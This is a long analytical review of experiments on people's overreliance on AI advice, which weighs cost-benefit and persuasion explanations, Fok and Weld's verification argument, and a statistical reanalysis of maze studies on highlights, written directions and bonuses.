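With only two possible answers, 35% accuracy means people accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. People who saw only the claim gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time, so the explanation accounts for some, but not most, of the agreement. Readers also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests the wrong ones rarely made them look more closely.

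Here too, accepting the answer was a reasonable choice. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so a worker who accepted all of them would have beaten the 74% that people achieved. The group that saw only the explanation also had nothing to check it against. The results for the group that saw both the passages and the explanation are harder to explain on the cost-benefit view. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the passages alone, so they had apparently done the reading. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw just the passages. If that difference is real, the explanation swayed people who had already put in most of the effort of checking. But each group had only 16 people, so the difference could be chance.

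Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims. The group that saw both arguments did not see ChatGPT's verdict, so the benefit may have come from removing the verdict rather than adding the opposing argument.

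*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the remedy again with the AI's answer visible. High-school graduates received problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with answers from an AI that was right half the time. They accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58.0% with an argument for the answer, and 46.9% with arguments on both sides. They accepted 60.4%, 74.0% and 67.7% of right answers under the same three conditions.

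One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. These results don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that such explanations are "persuasive but not informative". The benefit of arguing both sides is also uncertain, because each condition had only 25 people judging four wrong answers each, and the improvement over no explanation was about seven judgements in a hundred.

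Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of an argument from that of a bare answer. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence. At the end, an AI disagreed with each student about the correct answer they were most confident in. Some students saw a single message stating the wrong answer, and 17% of them switched to it. Others talked with the AI for up to five minutes, and 42% switched. Unlike a fixed explanation, the AI in the conversations could respond to objections, so this result is probably an upper estimate of how persuasive written reasons can be.

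Without feedback, the students also had trouble learning whether to trust the AI. Before that last question, the AI had argued either for the right answer all four times or for the wrong answer all four times. When students were told the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded 67% of them and the unreliable one 21%. When they were not told, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. So a user's belief about an AI's accuracy, which the cost-benefit view relies on, may have little to do with the AI's record.

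In some conditions, students were persuaded more often when the AI was right. In the first conversations of two earlier experiments, when the AI disagreed with students, it persuaded 84% of them when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. Students had been confident about these questions, and Jones and colleagues think people need some knowledge of a subject to recognise a bad argument about it.

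### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is a person's liking for effortful thought, which psychologists measure with a short questionnaire. Both views predict that people high in it will accept fewer wrong answers. The cost-benefit view predicts this because they mind the effort of thinking less, and the persuasion view because they depend less on surface cues such as a confident tone. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) summarises earlier research as supporting this prediction, but the data are less consistent.

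Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score for need for cognition. With the ordinary explanations, high scorers accepted 77% of the wrong suggestions and low scorers accepted 50%, the reverse of the prediction. Low scorers accepted fewer because they more often picked a different wrong ingredient, not because they were better at catching errors. Both groups found the right ingredient less than 10% of the time. Forcing reduced overreliance by about a quarter in each group, to 57% for high scorers and 37% for low scorers. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy thinking, because only they improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. But both groups improved significantly at choosing which ingredient to replace.

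Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, report that the same explanation can have opposite effects on people low and high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. They reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some saw how much each feature, such as income, had contributed to the prediction for that applicant. Others saw a more general summary of the model's rules or behaviour. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the feature scores reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% in the low group but raised it from 17% to about 24% in the high group. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage more with the explanation and so rationalise the AI's mistake.

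That would be a problem for any design that relies on people thinking harder, but the evidence is weak. The result comes from 133 decisions and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the published regression. Its coefficients imply overreliance between about 62% and 81% for the job applications, although the effect is in the same direction.

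Two newer studies differ on how much need for cognition matters. Jones and colleagues found that students high in the trait were the best at resisting persuasion. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), the trait did not predict how often people chose to use AI on a task, but a favourable attitude to AI did. Both findings could be right, because choosing to use an AI is a different decision from accepting its answer.

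### Whether these experiments can separate the two views

Much of this evidence fits both views. The studies by Buçinca and colleagues and by Si and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer without reasons, and participants in both would have done better by copying the AI every time. Their high overreliance could therefore come from misplaced trust or from a sensible decision to save effort.

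Experiments that compared answers with and without explanations are more informative. Bansal and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues all found that explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong answer in some conditions. But the effect of a fixed explanation may be modest. Kim and colleagues measured it at under five percentage points, and Palod and colleagues at about four.

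The cost-benefit view can fit these results only if the explanations made the AI seem more accurate. To test that, researchers would have to ask people how accurate they think the AI is, with and without explanations, and also measure how long checking takes. None of these experiments did both. If acceptance rose while believed accuracy stayed the same, anchoring would explain the rise better than the cost-benefit view.

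The persuasion view can be just as hard to refute if every accepted answer counts as persuasion. But its strict form, which holds that people don't inspect reasons, makes a prediction that could prove false. It predicts that people will be as likely to accept an answer when a fault in the reasons is easy to see as when it is hard to see. The contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment count against this, since they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by almost 14 points. However, the researchers did not plant those contradictions, and only three questions had them. A better test would give people the same reasons in two formats that differ only in how much work it takes to find the fault.

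## The view that explanations help only where they let the user verify the answer

A test of that kind needs explanations that contain an error a patient reader could find. Fok and Weld argue that most explanations in the research literature don't, and that a user can study them for as long as they like and still not know whether the prediction is right. If so, neither making explanations easier to read nor reading them more carefully would help much.

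Their claim is about single decisions and complementary performance, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. It has three premises:

1. An explanation improves joint decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the prediction, meaning find out whether it is correct.
2. Most explanations that researchers have tested describe how the model reached its prediction, which doesn't let the user verify it.
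3. Many tasks don't allow verification, whatever the explanation.

The argument for the first premise starts with a task in which an AI predicts whether a maze has a way through. A user who sees only "yes" or "no" can accept the answer blindly, which makes the team as accurate as the AI, or ignore it and solve the maze, which makes the team as accurate as the user. Neither policy makes the team more accurate than both the AI and the user alone. A user who also sees the AI's route can follow it, accept the answer if the route works, and spend effort solving only the other mazes.

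Even a very bad AI would be useful if its explanations always showed whether its answer was right. Fok and Weld imagine a person sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. The person is right 80% of the time alone. With such explanations, the person accepts the AI's right answers and solves the rest alone, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% accuracy.

The second premise rests on the ways a model's reasons can mislead a user. A wrong prediction may come with a plausible reason, like the praise for special effects in the film review described earlier, and a bad reason may tempt the user to reject a correct prediction. Even a user who resists that temptation has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

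*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that even a faithful explanation of a model that predicts well doesn't justify conclusions about how the phenomenon itself works.

A recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also fits the second premise. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The score for appropriate reliance rose, but the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

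### How earlier studies divide

Fok and Weld sorted the 29 tests in their survey by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance.

| Explanation allows verification | Complementary performance | Number of tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting income, spotting fake hotel reviews, treating sepsis |
| No | Unclear | 3 | Bansal and colleagues' review and LSAT tasks |
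| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, quiz trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia |

Three results are classed as unclear because people also achieved complementary performance with only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The two exceptions missing from the table's examples are sets of multiple-choice questions for which people got written reasons interactively. All 18 tests of importance scores are in the "no" rows. Written reasons appear in four of the five exceptions and three of the other tests, so putting an explanation into words doesn't by itself prevent verification.

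The two columns match closely, but Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves, to experiments whose results were already published. They also had to choose "yes" or "no" for something they describe as a spectrum. Some of the choices are debatable. For example, written arguments about a long document count as not allowing verification, while an interactive exchange about a long text counts as allowing it. Someone who didn't know the results might have labelled these differently.

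Some of the failures also had little to do with the explanations. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews that produced one of the 21 negative results. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker with access to both sets of answers would barely have beaten the AI alone, so no explanation could have led to much complementary performance.

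*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations. It found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions. This fits Fok and Weld's conclusion that useful explanations are rare, but it doesn't show that explanations fail because they don't let users verify the answer.

### Finding an answer and checking it

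Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate, the computer scientist's term for extra information that makes an answer quick to check. One of their examples is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match. A network of 20 points has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible colourings, but checking one takes a single look at each connection. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2025), in *Certificates in AI*, discuss machine-learning systems that produce certificates with their results. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, notes that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if users could tell which 10% of its answers were wrong.

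To confirm that a maze has a way out, a user has to follow an unbroken route from the entrance to the exit. A drawn route lets the user do this, but if that route is blocked, another might still be open. Vasconcelos and colleagues used what they call "perfect" explanations in their maze experiments, whereas a real system might draw a bad route to the right exit.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. If the user wants to know which of three exits is closest to the start, a route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to every exit would solve the problem, though they haven't tested this. Even then, the user could only check that the routes were open and compare their lengths, and a shorter route to one of the rejected exits might still exist.

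Suppose an AI predicts that the top-left digit of a sudoku is 7 and gives a completed grid as its explanation. The user can verify the grid by checking that it keeps the printed digits and has every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in each row, column and three-by-three box. Checking these 27 groups of nine cells is tedious but much easier than solving a hard puzzle. A proper sudoku has only one solution, so a valid grid proves that the 7 is right.

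Fok and Weld connect such puzzles to research on human groups by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues. On problems with a demonstrable solution, a group needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that person had the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it and the others knew enough to recognise it. Verification therefore depends on the user as well as the explanation, since someone who doesn't know a puzzle's rules can't check a completed grid.

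A reliable source that states the answer can settle a question such as where Albert Einstein was born. An explanation can supply the passage, but the user must also know that it is genuine and that the source is trustworthy. If a language model might have invented the quotation, the user has to open the source. Other factual questions are harder to settle this way. For instance, no single passage can confirm that nobody has ever studied a certain drug in children.

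Courts sometimes use software to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within, say, two years. A judge who must decide today can't check the forecast conclusively, because that requires waiting two years and looking at the records. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, even waiting won't show whether the forecast was right.

No explanation can fill this gap, because the case file doesn't determine what will happen. Suppose 60% of defendants with identical files are arrested again. The best forecast for each of them is "yes", and it will be wrong for 40%. A perfectly faithful account of how the model weighed age and past arrests would read the same for those who are arrested again and those who aren't.

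### A limit on what checking can show

In the earlier inequality, V(q − a) > c, Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on the reward, V, and the effort of checking, c, while Fok and Weld focus on q, the user's accuracy after checking. If studying an explanation doesn't raise q above the AI's accuracy, a, checking isn't worthwhile, no matter how large the reward is or how easy the format makes checking.

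The cost-benefit view concerns how much effort it takes to check an explanation, while Fok and Weld focus on whether the explanation lets the user verify the answer. A patient user can verify written maze directions by testing every step, but this takes a lot of effort. A judge can read the importance scores for a recidivism forecast in seconds, but they don't show whether the forecast will come true.

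The cost-benefit view predicts that higher pay will reduce overreliance, but Fok and Weld's view implies that it will do so only when the explanation can reveal an error, as written maze directions can. Higher pay might lead people to spend longer on the recidivism scores, but the scores still wouldn't help them tell right forecasts from wrong ones.

The views are compatible. Fok and Weld concede that a partial check can be enough if it saves sufficient effort, and they expect a drawing of 90% of a maze route to help. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that they don't know whether their results extend to tasks without a correct answer, and that some explanations, such as importance scores, don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is true.

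Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, part of its design guidance for AI products, recommends explanations that help users verify the answer and illustrates them with maze and question-answering examples. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with users.

### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

It seems harsh to blame users for accepting wrong answers they could not have detected, so Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the user follows the AI when, given what they know, it can be expected to outperform them, and otherwise follows their own judgement.

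Suppose a loan officer receives two identical applications. The AI predicts that both applicants will repay. The officer knows that the AI usually judges such cases better than people do, and approves both loans. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded standard, the officer relied appropriately on the AI for the loan that was repaid and overrelied on it for the one that defaulted. Under the strategy-graded standard, both decisions were appropriate, since the officer had no way to tell the applications apart.

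The standards can also give different results when the AI is right. An officer might know that the AI does badly on farm loans but still approve one on its advice. That decision is overreliance by the strategy-graded standard, even if the farmer repays the loan. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes overreliance, in the usual outcome-graded sense, as a failure to verify AI decisions appropriately. That description fits the maze experiments but not the loan that went bad.

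Reasonable reliance on an AI depends on what the user knows. Users who know only how accurate the AI has been can only follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever has the better record, so the team can't be more accurate than the better of the two. Knowing details of the case allows a better policy. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often gets such scenes wrong. The AI's answer can also help users decide when to rely on it. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a user can accept its positive results and examine only the negative ones.

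Outcome-graded reliance is also a poor guide to how well a team performs. Blake, who is right 50% of the time working alone, gets the same AI and the same perfect explanations as Avery. Both accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, so their reliance is almost perfect by the outcome-graded standard. But Blake's team is right 55% of the time, while Avery's is right 82% of the time.

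A drawback of the strategy-graded standard is that researchers must work out what a sensible user would have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues propose comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI, and compare it with the ideal decision-maker's level. This separates following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten questions, and the AI is more likely to be right on six. Someone who follows it on all ten relies on it too much, while someone who follows it on six, but not the same six, has the right level of reliance and poor discrimination.

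Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalyzed Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. General warnings to trust the AI less would therefore have helped less than information about which answers to doubt.

The size of that loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In the main analysis, this imaginary person learns from the experiment's own data and in effect knows who was right on every question, which is close to grading by outcome again. Guo, Wu and colleagues say a more realistic version, which groups similar questions together, supports the same conclusions.

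The strategy-graded standard has not replaced the older one. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and describe three approaches to measuring appropriate reliance, all of which still classify decisions by whether the AI's advice was right.

### Help without proof

One objection is that evidence can improve a decision without proving anything. Fok and Weld mention a lung cancer detector that highlights a mark outside the lung. Suppose the detector is right on 800 of 1,000 scans, and it highlights such marks on 5% of the scans it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Then 100 predictions have such a highlight, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. A doctor who is right 60% of the time, including on these scans, should use their own judgment on those 100 and accept the detector's other predictions. Together they get 760 + 60 = 820 scans right, compared with 800 for the detector alone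 and 600 for the doctor alone, although no highlight proved a diagnosis wrong.

Fok and Weld can reply that this is partial verification, and such helpful signals are rare because wrong predictions usually come with plausible reasons. If the suspicious highlights appeared on only 6% of wrong predictions, the detector would be right on 40 of the 52 scans that had them (77%), so the doctor should ignore the warning.

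The claim that explanations help only through verification is almost true by definition if verification includes any evidence that improves a user's judgement. The claim is more useful as a prediction that weak evidence will rarely be enough for complementary performance.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object to the theory more directly. An explanation is computed from the case and the prediction, so an ideal reasoner who already has both learns nothing new from it. Real people overlook things, and an explanation can help them use information they already had. A highlight on vague praise in a hotel review, for example, might remind a reader that fake reviews often lack detail. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that being verifiable and being useful are the same only when the explanation itself reveals the right answer.

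Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two experiments to show how much the benefit of explanations depends on the task. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighting influential words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar example reviews raised it by 8. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The explanations in those tasks contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements had missed. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest first testing people without explanations to find out what they overlook.

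The hotel result is weaker support than it seems, because highlights on random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Much of the gain may therefore have come from participants becoming more willing to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. The teams also remained less accurate than the AI alone, so the experiment doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's claim about complementary performance. It does show that explanations can improve people's decisions without producing complementary performance.

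*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides some indirect support for the value of partial evidence. People improved more over working alone when the AI model offered more information that their own decisions lacked. However, this finding concerns the information in an AI's predictions, not its explanations, and outperforming people working alone is an easier standard than also outperforming the AI alone.

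Explanations might also teach users where a model fails. A radiologist who keeps seeing highlights on one scanner's label could learn to distrust the model's readings of that scanner's images. This would help in later cases, perhaps even those without an explanation. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help in this way, and limit their argument to isolated decisions.

There is little evidence on how much people learn this way. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance one decision at a time and rarely examine how it develops. Learning also requires feedback. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment, for example, couldn't reliably tell a good AI from a bad one unless they saw the right answers.

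Explanations also have uses that don't depend on complementary performance. Fok and Weld list debugging, audits and the European Union's data protection law, which they say includes a "right to explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and explains that the applicant earns €20,000 a year, when the true figure is €32,000. The applicant can contest the refusal even though nobody knows whether they would have repaid the loan. The explanation must be faithful, because correcting the figure won't change the decision if the model refused the loan for another reason.

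Making a decision easier to contest is different from making it more acceptable. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) cites a study of content moderation in which people saw the reasons for removing a post. Participants found removals by humans and AI together more trustworthy and acceptable than the same removals by humans alone. A platform may want this, but a user who finds a mistaken removal acceptable has less reason to appeal.

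## Do cheaper checks reduce overreliance? The maze experiments

A maze is a good test of effort because a patient user can check the AI's suggested exit using either a drawn route or written directions. If people accept more wrong exits when given written directions, the content of the explanation can't be the reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze studies with 731 online participants, varying the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the pay.

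### The set-up

The mazes were grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side, which the researchers call easy, medium and hard. Six online workers first tried them without an AI. An easy maze stayed in the study only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one failed.

Participants solved a few mazes alone and then practised with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback during the test that followed. People with the easy and medium mazes did 30 test mazes, and the AI suggested a wrong exit on six. The hard mazes took so long that people in that group did half as many, so they saw about three wrong suggestions each. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the first study, gives that number as four. Each person's overreliance score is therefore based on at most six decisions.

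The researchers also tried to keep participants' trust in the AI from affecting the results. They gave it no name, called its answers "suggestions" and spread its errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants wouldn't learn to distrust it on one kind of maze. In their pilot studies, changes as small as adding a progress bar had affected the results, so the findings may not apply to a commercial chatbot with a name and a friendly manner.

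The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80% to roughly match people's own, but the 83.5% that people scored in the pilots is an average across all three maze sizes. If each size counted equally and people solved nearly every easy maze, they were right on only about 75% of the larger ones. The AI may therefore have been slightly more accurate than participants on the larger mazes, and people who saw only its suggestion had some reason to take it.

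### Highlights on easy, medium and hard mazes

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In each half, 85 people worked on both easy and medium mazes, and the other 85 worked on hard ones.

Highlights reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard. The estimated reduction was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. For the easy and medium mazes, the intervals included zero, so there was no clear effect.

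The paper doesn't give the unit of these estimates, but they can't be percentage points. Each hard-maze group made only about 255 decisions on wrong suggestions, so a difference between two percentages would have a margin of error of about 9 points, not 1. One interval in a later study also reaches 154, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points.

The numbers make sense as differences in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it, so 50% acceptance means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A drop of 1.74 in log-odds multiplies the odds by e^(−1.74), or about 0.18. If people accepted 50% of wrong suggestions without a highlight, they would accept about 15% with one (0.18 / 1.18).

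The table shows the results for all three sizes, converted in the same way. The 50% starting rate is invented because the paper's tables list differences between groups, not the rates.

| Maze | Reduction in log-odds from highlights (95% interval) | What 50% overreliance would become |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% (10% to 84%) |
| Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% (11% to 58%) |
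| Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% (6% to 29%) |

Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as support for their prediction that an explanation helps more when the task is harder, because it saves more work. The study gives good evidence that highlights help on hard mazes, but weak evidence that they help more there than on easy or medium ones. The intervals for the easy and medium mazes both include 1.74, the hard-maze estimate, so highlights could have helped just as much there. The paper reports no direct test of whether the effect differs between sizes. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the hard-maze effect is 0.82 larger than the medium-maze effect, with an interval from about −0.7 to 2.3. In a figure caption in the workshop version, the researchers count the medium mazes as a success, although the estimate there is the same inconclusive 0.92.

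Explanations had little overreliance to reduce on the easy mazes, which can account for the missing effect there without assuming that people weighed the effort of checking. Among people who saw only the suggestion, the log-odds of accepting a wrong one were 3.97 lower on easy mazes than on medium ones. If they accepted 50% of wrong suggestions on the medium mazes, they would have accepted about 2% on the easy ones.

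The same figure casts doubt on one of the paper's ideas for designers, which is to make a task harder so that the explanation saves relatively more work. Going from easy to medium mazes raised the log-odds of overreliance by more than twice as much as highlights lowered them on hard mazes. Making a task harder would probably lead people to accept more errors, even with highlights.

People can also reduce overreliance by rejecting all of the AI's answers, including the right ones. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because highlights also made people more accurate overall on the hard mazes, though this analysis was exploratory.

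### The same route in words

For the second study, the researchers recruited 170 more people and gave them the route as written directions beside the maze. They compared this group with the 170 people from the first study who had seen highlights. The log-odds of accepting a wrong exit were 1.63 lower with highlights than with directions, on both the medium mazes (interval 0.56 to 2.78) and the hard ones (0.69 to 2.57). That is an odds ratio of about 0.2, which would lower a 50% rate of overreliance to 16%, or an 80% rate to 44%.

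These conversions apply to a typical person on a typical maze, because the statistical model gives each person and each maze a separate baseline. A group's average moves less if people differ a lot, because those who accept almost everything or almost nothing hardly change. For example, if people's baselines had a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, a group average of 50% would fall to about 26%.

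Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the strict persuasion view that people don't inspect reasons. Both groups received a route with the same fault, and people accepted fewer wrong exits when the fault was easier to see.

The comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to a format. The researchers recruited the written-directions group after the highlight group, using the same entry requirements, but the workers available can differ from day to day. A difference between the groups would have to be large to produce an odds ratio of 0.2, so the finding is probably real, though its size is less certain than the intervals suggest.

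Written directions did no better than a suggestion with no explanation on mazes of any size. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the directions didn't act as an extra signal for trust. That seems fair for the hard mazes, because their later estimates imply a difference of only 0.13 in log-odds between directions and no explanation, enough to turn 50% into 47%.

The results for the medium mazes are less clear. Highlights lowered the log-odds of overreliance by 1.63 compared with written directions, but by only 0.92 compared with the bare suggestion. Taken at face value, the directions raised the log-odds by about 0.7 compared with no explanation, enough to increase a 50% chance of overreliance to 67%. The two estimates come from separate analyses with wide intervals, so this increase may be noise, but the study doesn't rule out that written directions persuaded some people on the medium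 mazes.

According to the Stanford HAI article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the directions failed because checking them was as complex as solving the maze. The paper reports no checking times that would confirm this. Following a given route through a 50-by-50 grid ought to be easier than finding one among the dead ends, even if it is slow and tedious.

Highlights may also have worked without anyone weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. A person who glances at the maze may just notice a red line running through a wall. The cost-benefit view describes a choice between strategies, even if a largely unconscious one, and noticing something doesn't require a choice. Timing people or tracking their eyes could help show whether they followed the line from the start or spotted the fault by accident.

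### A fault that is hard to miss

The third study made the fault still more obvious. The highlighted line either stopped at the wall it would have had to cross or continued past it in blue. Sixteen new people did the hard mazes with the first version and 15 with the second. The researchers compared them with the 255 people who had already done the hard mazes with a bare suggestion, a highlight or written directions. The researchers had no preregistered hypotheses and call the study exploratory.

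People who saw the blue line accepted none of the wrong suggestions. With the line that stopped at the wall, the log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 3.34 lower than with a bare suggestion (interval 1.31 to 5.36), enough to cut a 50% acceptance rate to about 3%. But the stopped line was not clearly better than an ordinary highlight (estimated advantage 1.48, interval −0.49 to 3.60).

The blue line also produces the interval that runs up to 154. When nobody accepts a wrong answer, the odds of accepting one are zero, and zero has no finite logarithm, so we can tell from the model that the reduction was large but not how large.

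Vasconcelos and colleagues wondered whether some overreliance would always remain, and they found no such minimum. But 15 people who each saw about three wrong suggestions made only about 45 decisions on them. Even if 18% of people would accept at least one of the three, a sample of 15 would contain no such person about 5% of the time. The researchers also say more participants are needed. Their other conclusion, that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong, is almost true by definition.

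The participants may not have checked the route. They had practised with feedback, so they could have learned that blue means wrong and stopped looking at the walls. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heat map, which marks punctuation when the prediction is wrong, would help users in the same way.

The blue line is also unrealistic as an aid for mazes. A program that turns the line blue at a wall has already detected the error, so a real maze AI with that ability would discard the route and look for another. The blue line is a better model for cases where software can find a fault but can't fix it. For example, a program might detect that a cited article doesn't exist and mark the citation, but be unable to identify the right source.

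### Paying for right answers

In the fourth study, 114 new people did hard mazes. They earned a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half saw the AI's suggestion with highlights, and half saw only the suggestion.

The larger bonus lowered the log-odds of accepting a wrong exit by 0.93 (interval 0.41 to 1.46), which would reduce a 50% chance of accepting it to 28%. Highlights lowered the log-odds by 2.47 (interval 1.72 to 3.36), which would reduce a 50% chance to 8%. The benefit of highlights on hard mazes therefore appeared again in a new sample, and it is the best-supported result of the series.

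The bonus reduced overreliance, as the inequality from the cost-benefit view predicts, but the effect was modest for the money. Paying 50 times as much cut the odds of overreliance by a factor of 2.5, while the highlight cut them by a factor of about 12. At 50 cents each, the eight mazes in the better-paid half could cost up to $4 per person, which is what participants in the other maze studies earned for a whole session.

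Because every participant was offered both bonuses, differences between people can't explain the result. But participants notice when the bonus changes and may guess what the researchers hope to see. Each participant also saw only two wrong suggestions at each bonus level.

The researchers estimated the effects of the bonus and the highlights in separate models, so the published results can't show whether the bonus worked better with highlights. That comparison would have been a sharper test. In the earlier example with an 80% accurate AI, a 50-cent bonus made a check worthwhile if it took up to 27 seconds. That is probably enough time to follow a line through a maze, but perhaps not to solve a 50-by-50 maze from scratch. If money were the only motive, the larger bonus should therefore have helped mostly the people with highlights. If it helped both groups equally, people may have tried harder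 to solve the mazes themselves.

### What people give up for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much people value an explanation, using a procedure called cognitive effort discounting. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) introduced the procedure in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* with a memory task in which people watch a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places back. The task gets harder as N increases.

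Participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the easiest level for less, starting at $1. The offer for the easiest level fell each time they chose it and rose each time they chose the harder one, with each change half as large as the one before. After six choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the person liked both options equally. Younger adults valued repeating the N = 4 level for $2 as much as repeating the easiest level for 98 cents, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder work. Older adults would give up $1.60.

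In the maze version, 76 participants chose between 100 credits without an explanation and a smaller amount with one, starting at 50. A participant willing to take the explanation with any offer of at least 70 credits would refuse 50, accept 75, refuse 62.5, refuse 68.75 and accept 71.9. The final value would be 70.3, so the explanation's estimated worth would be 100 − 70.3 = 29.7 credits, close to the true 30.

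This works because each choice halves the range in which the person's limit can lie, a method known as binary search. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their procedure as equivalent to a binary search, but the formula they print is something else. If R_t is the current offer, the printed formula for the next one is

R_(t+1) = (R_t + 100) / 2 if the person refuses the explanation,

R_(t+1) = (R_t + R_(t−1)) / 2 if the person takes it,

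with R_0 = 0. A person who takes the explanation for 50 credits is next offered (50 + 0) / 2 = 25. If they take that too, the formula gives (25 + 50) / 2 = 37.5. The offer goes up, although the person has just shown that they would settle for less. The table follows someone who takes the explanation every time.

| Choice | Offer under binary search | Offer under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
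| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 34.4 |
| Final value | 1.6 | 32.8 |

For this person, binary search would give the explanation a value of 98.4 credits. The printed formula gives 67.2, the highest value it can produce for any pattern of choices. The formula is also wrong for the person with the 70-credit limit, giving 23.4 credits instead of 29.7.

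The printed formula is probably a misprint, since the text says that the offer for the easier option falls when a participant chooses it, as in Westbrook and colleagues' original procedure. If the software did use the printed formula, it understated how much explanations were worth to the people who liked them most. The amounts in credits would then be unreliable, though highlights could still have been valued more highly than written directions.

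On medium mazes, people valued highlights 18.61 credits more than written directions (interval 9.51 to 27.79). They also valued highlights 16.96 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5.22 to 28.7). On a medium maze, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the advantage of highlights over directions was only 1.9 cents per maze, or less than six seconds' work at the study's base pay of 20 cents a minute.

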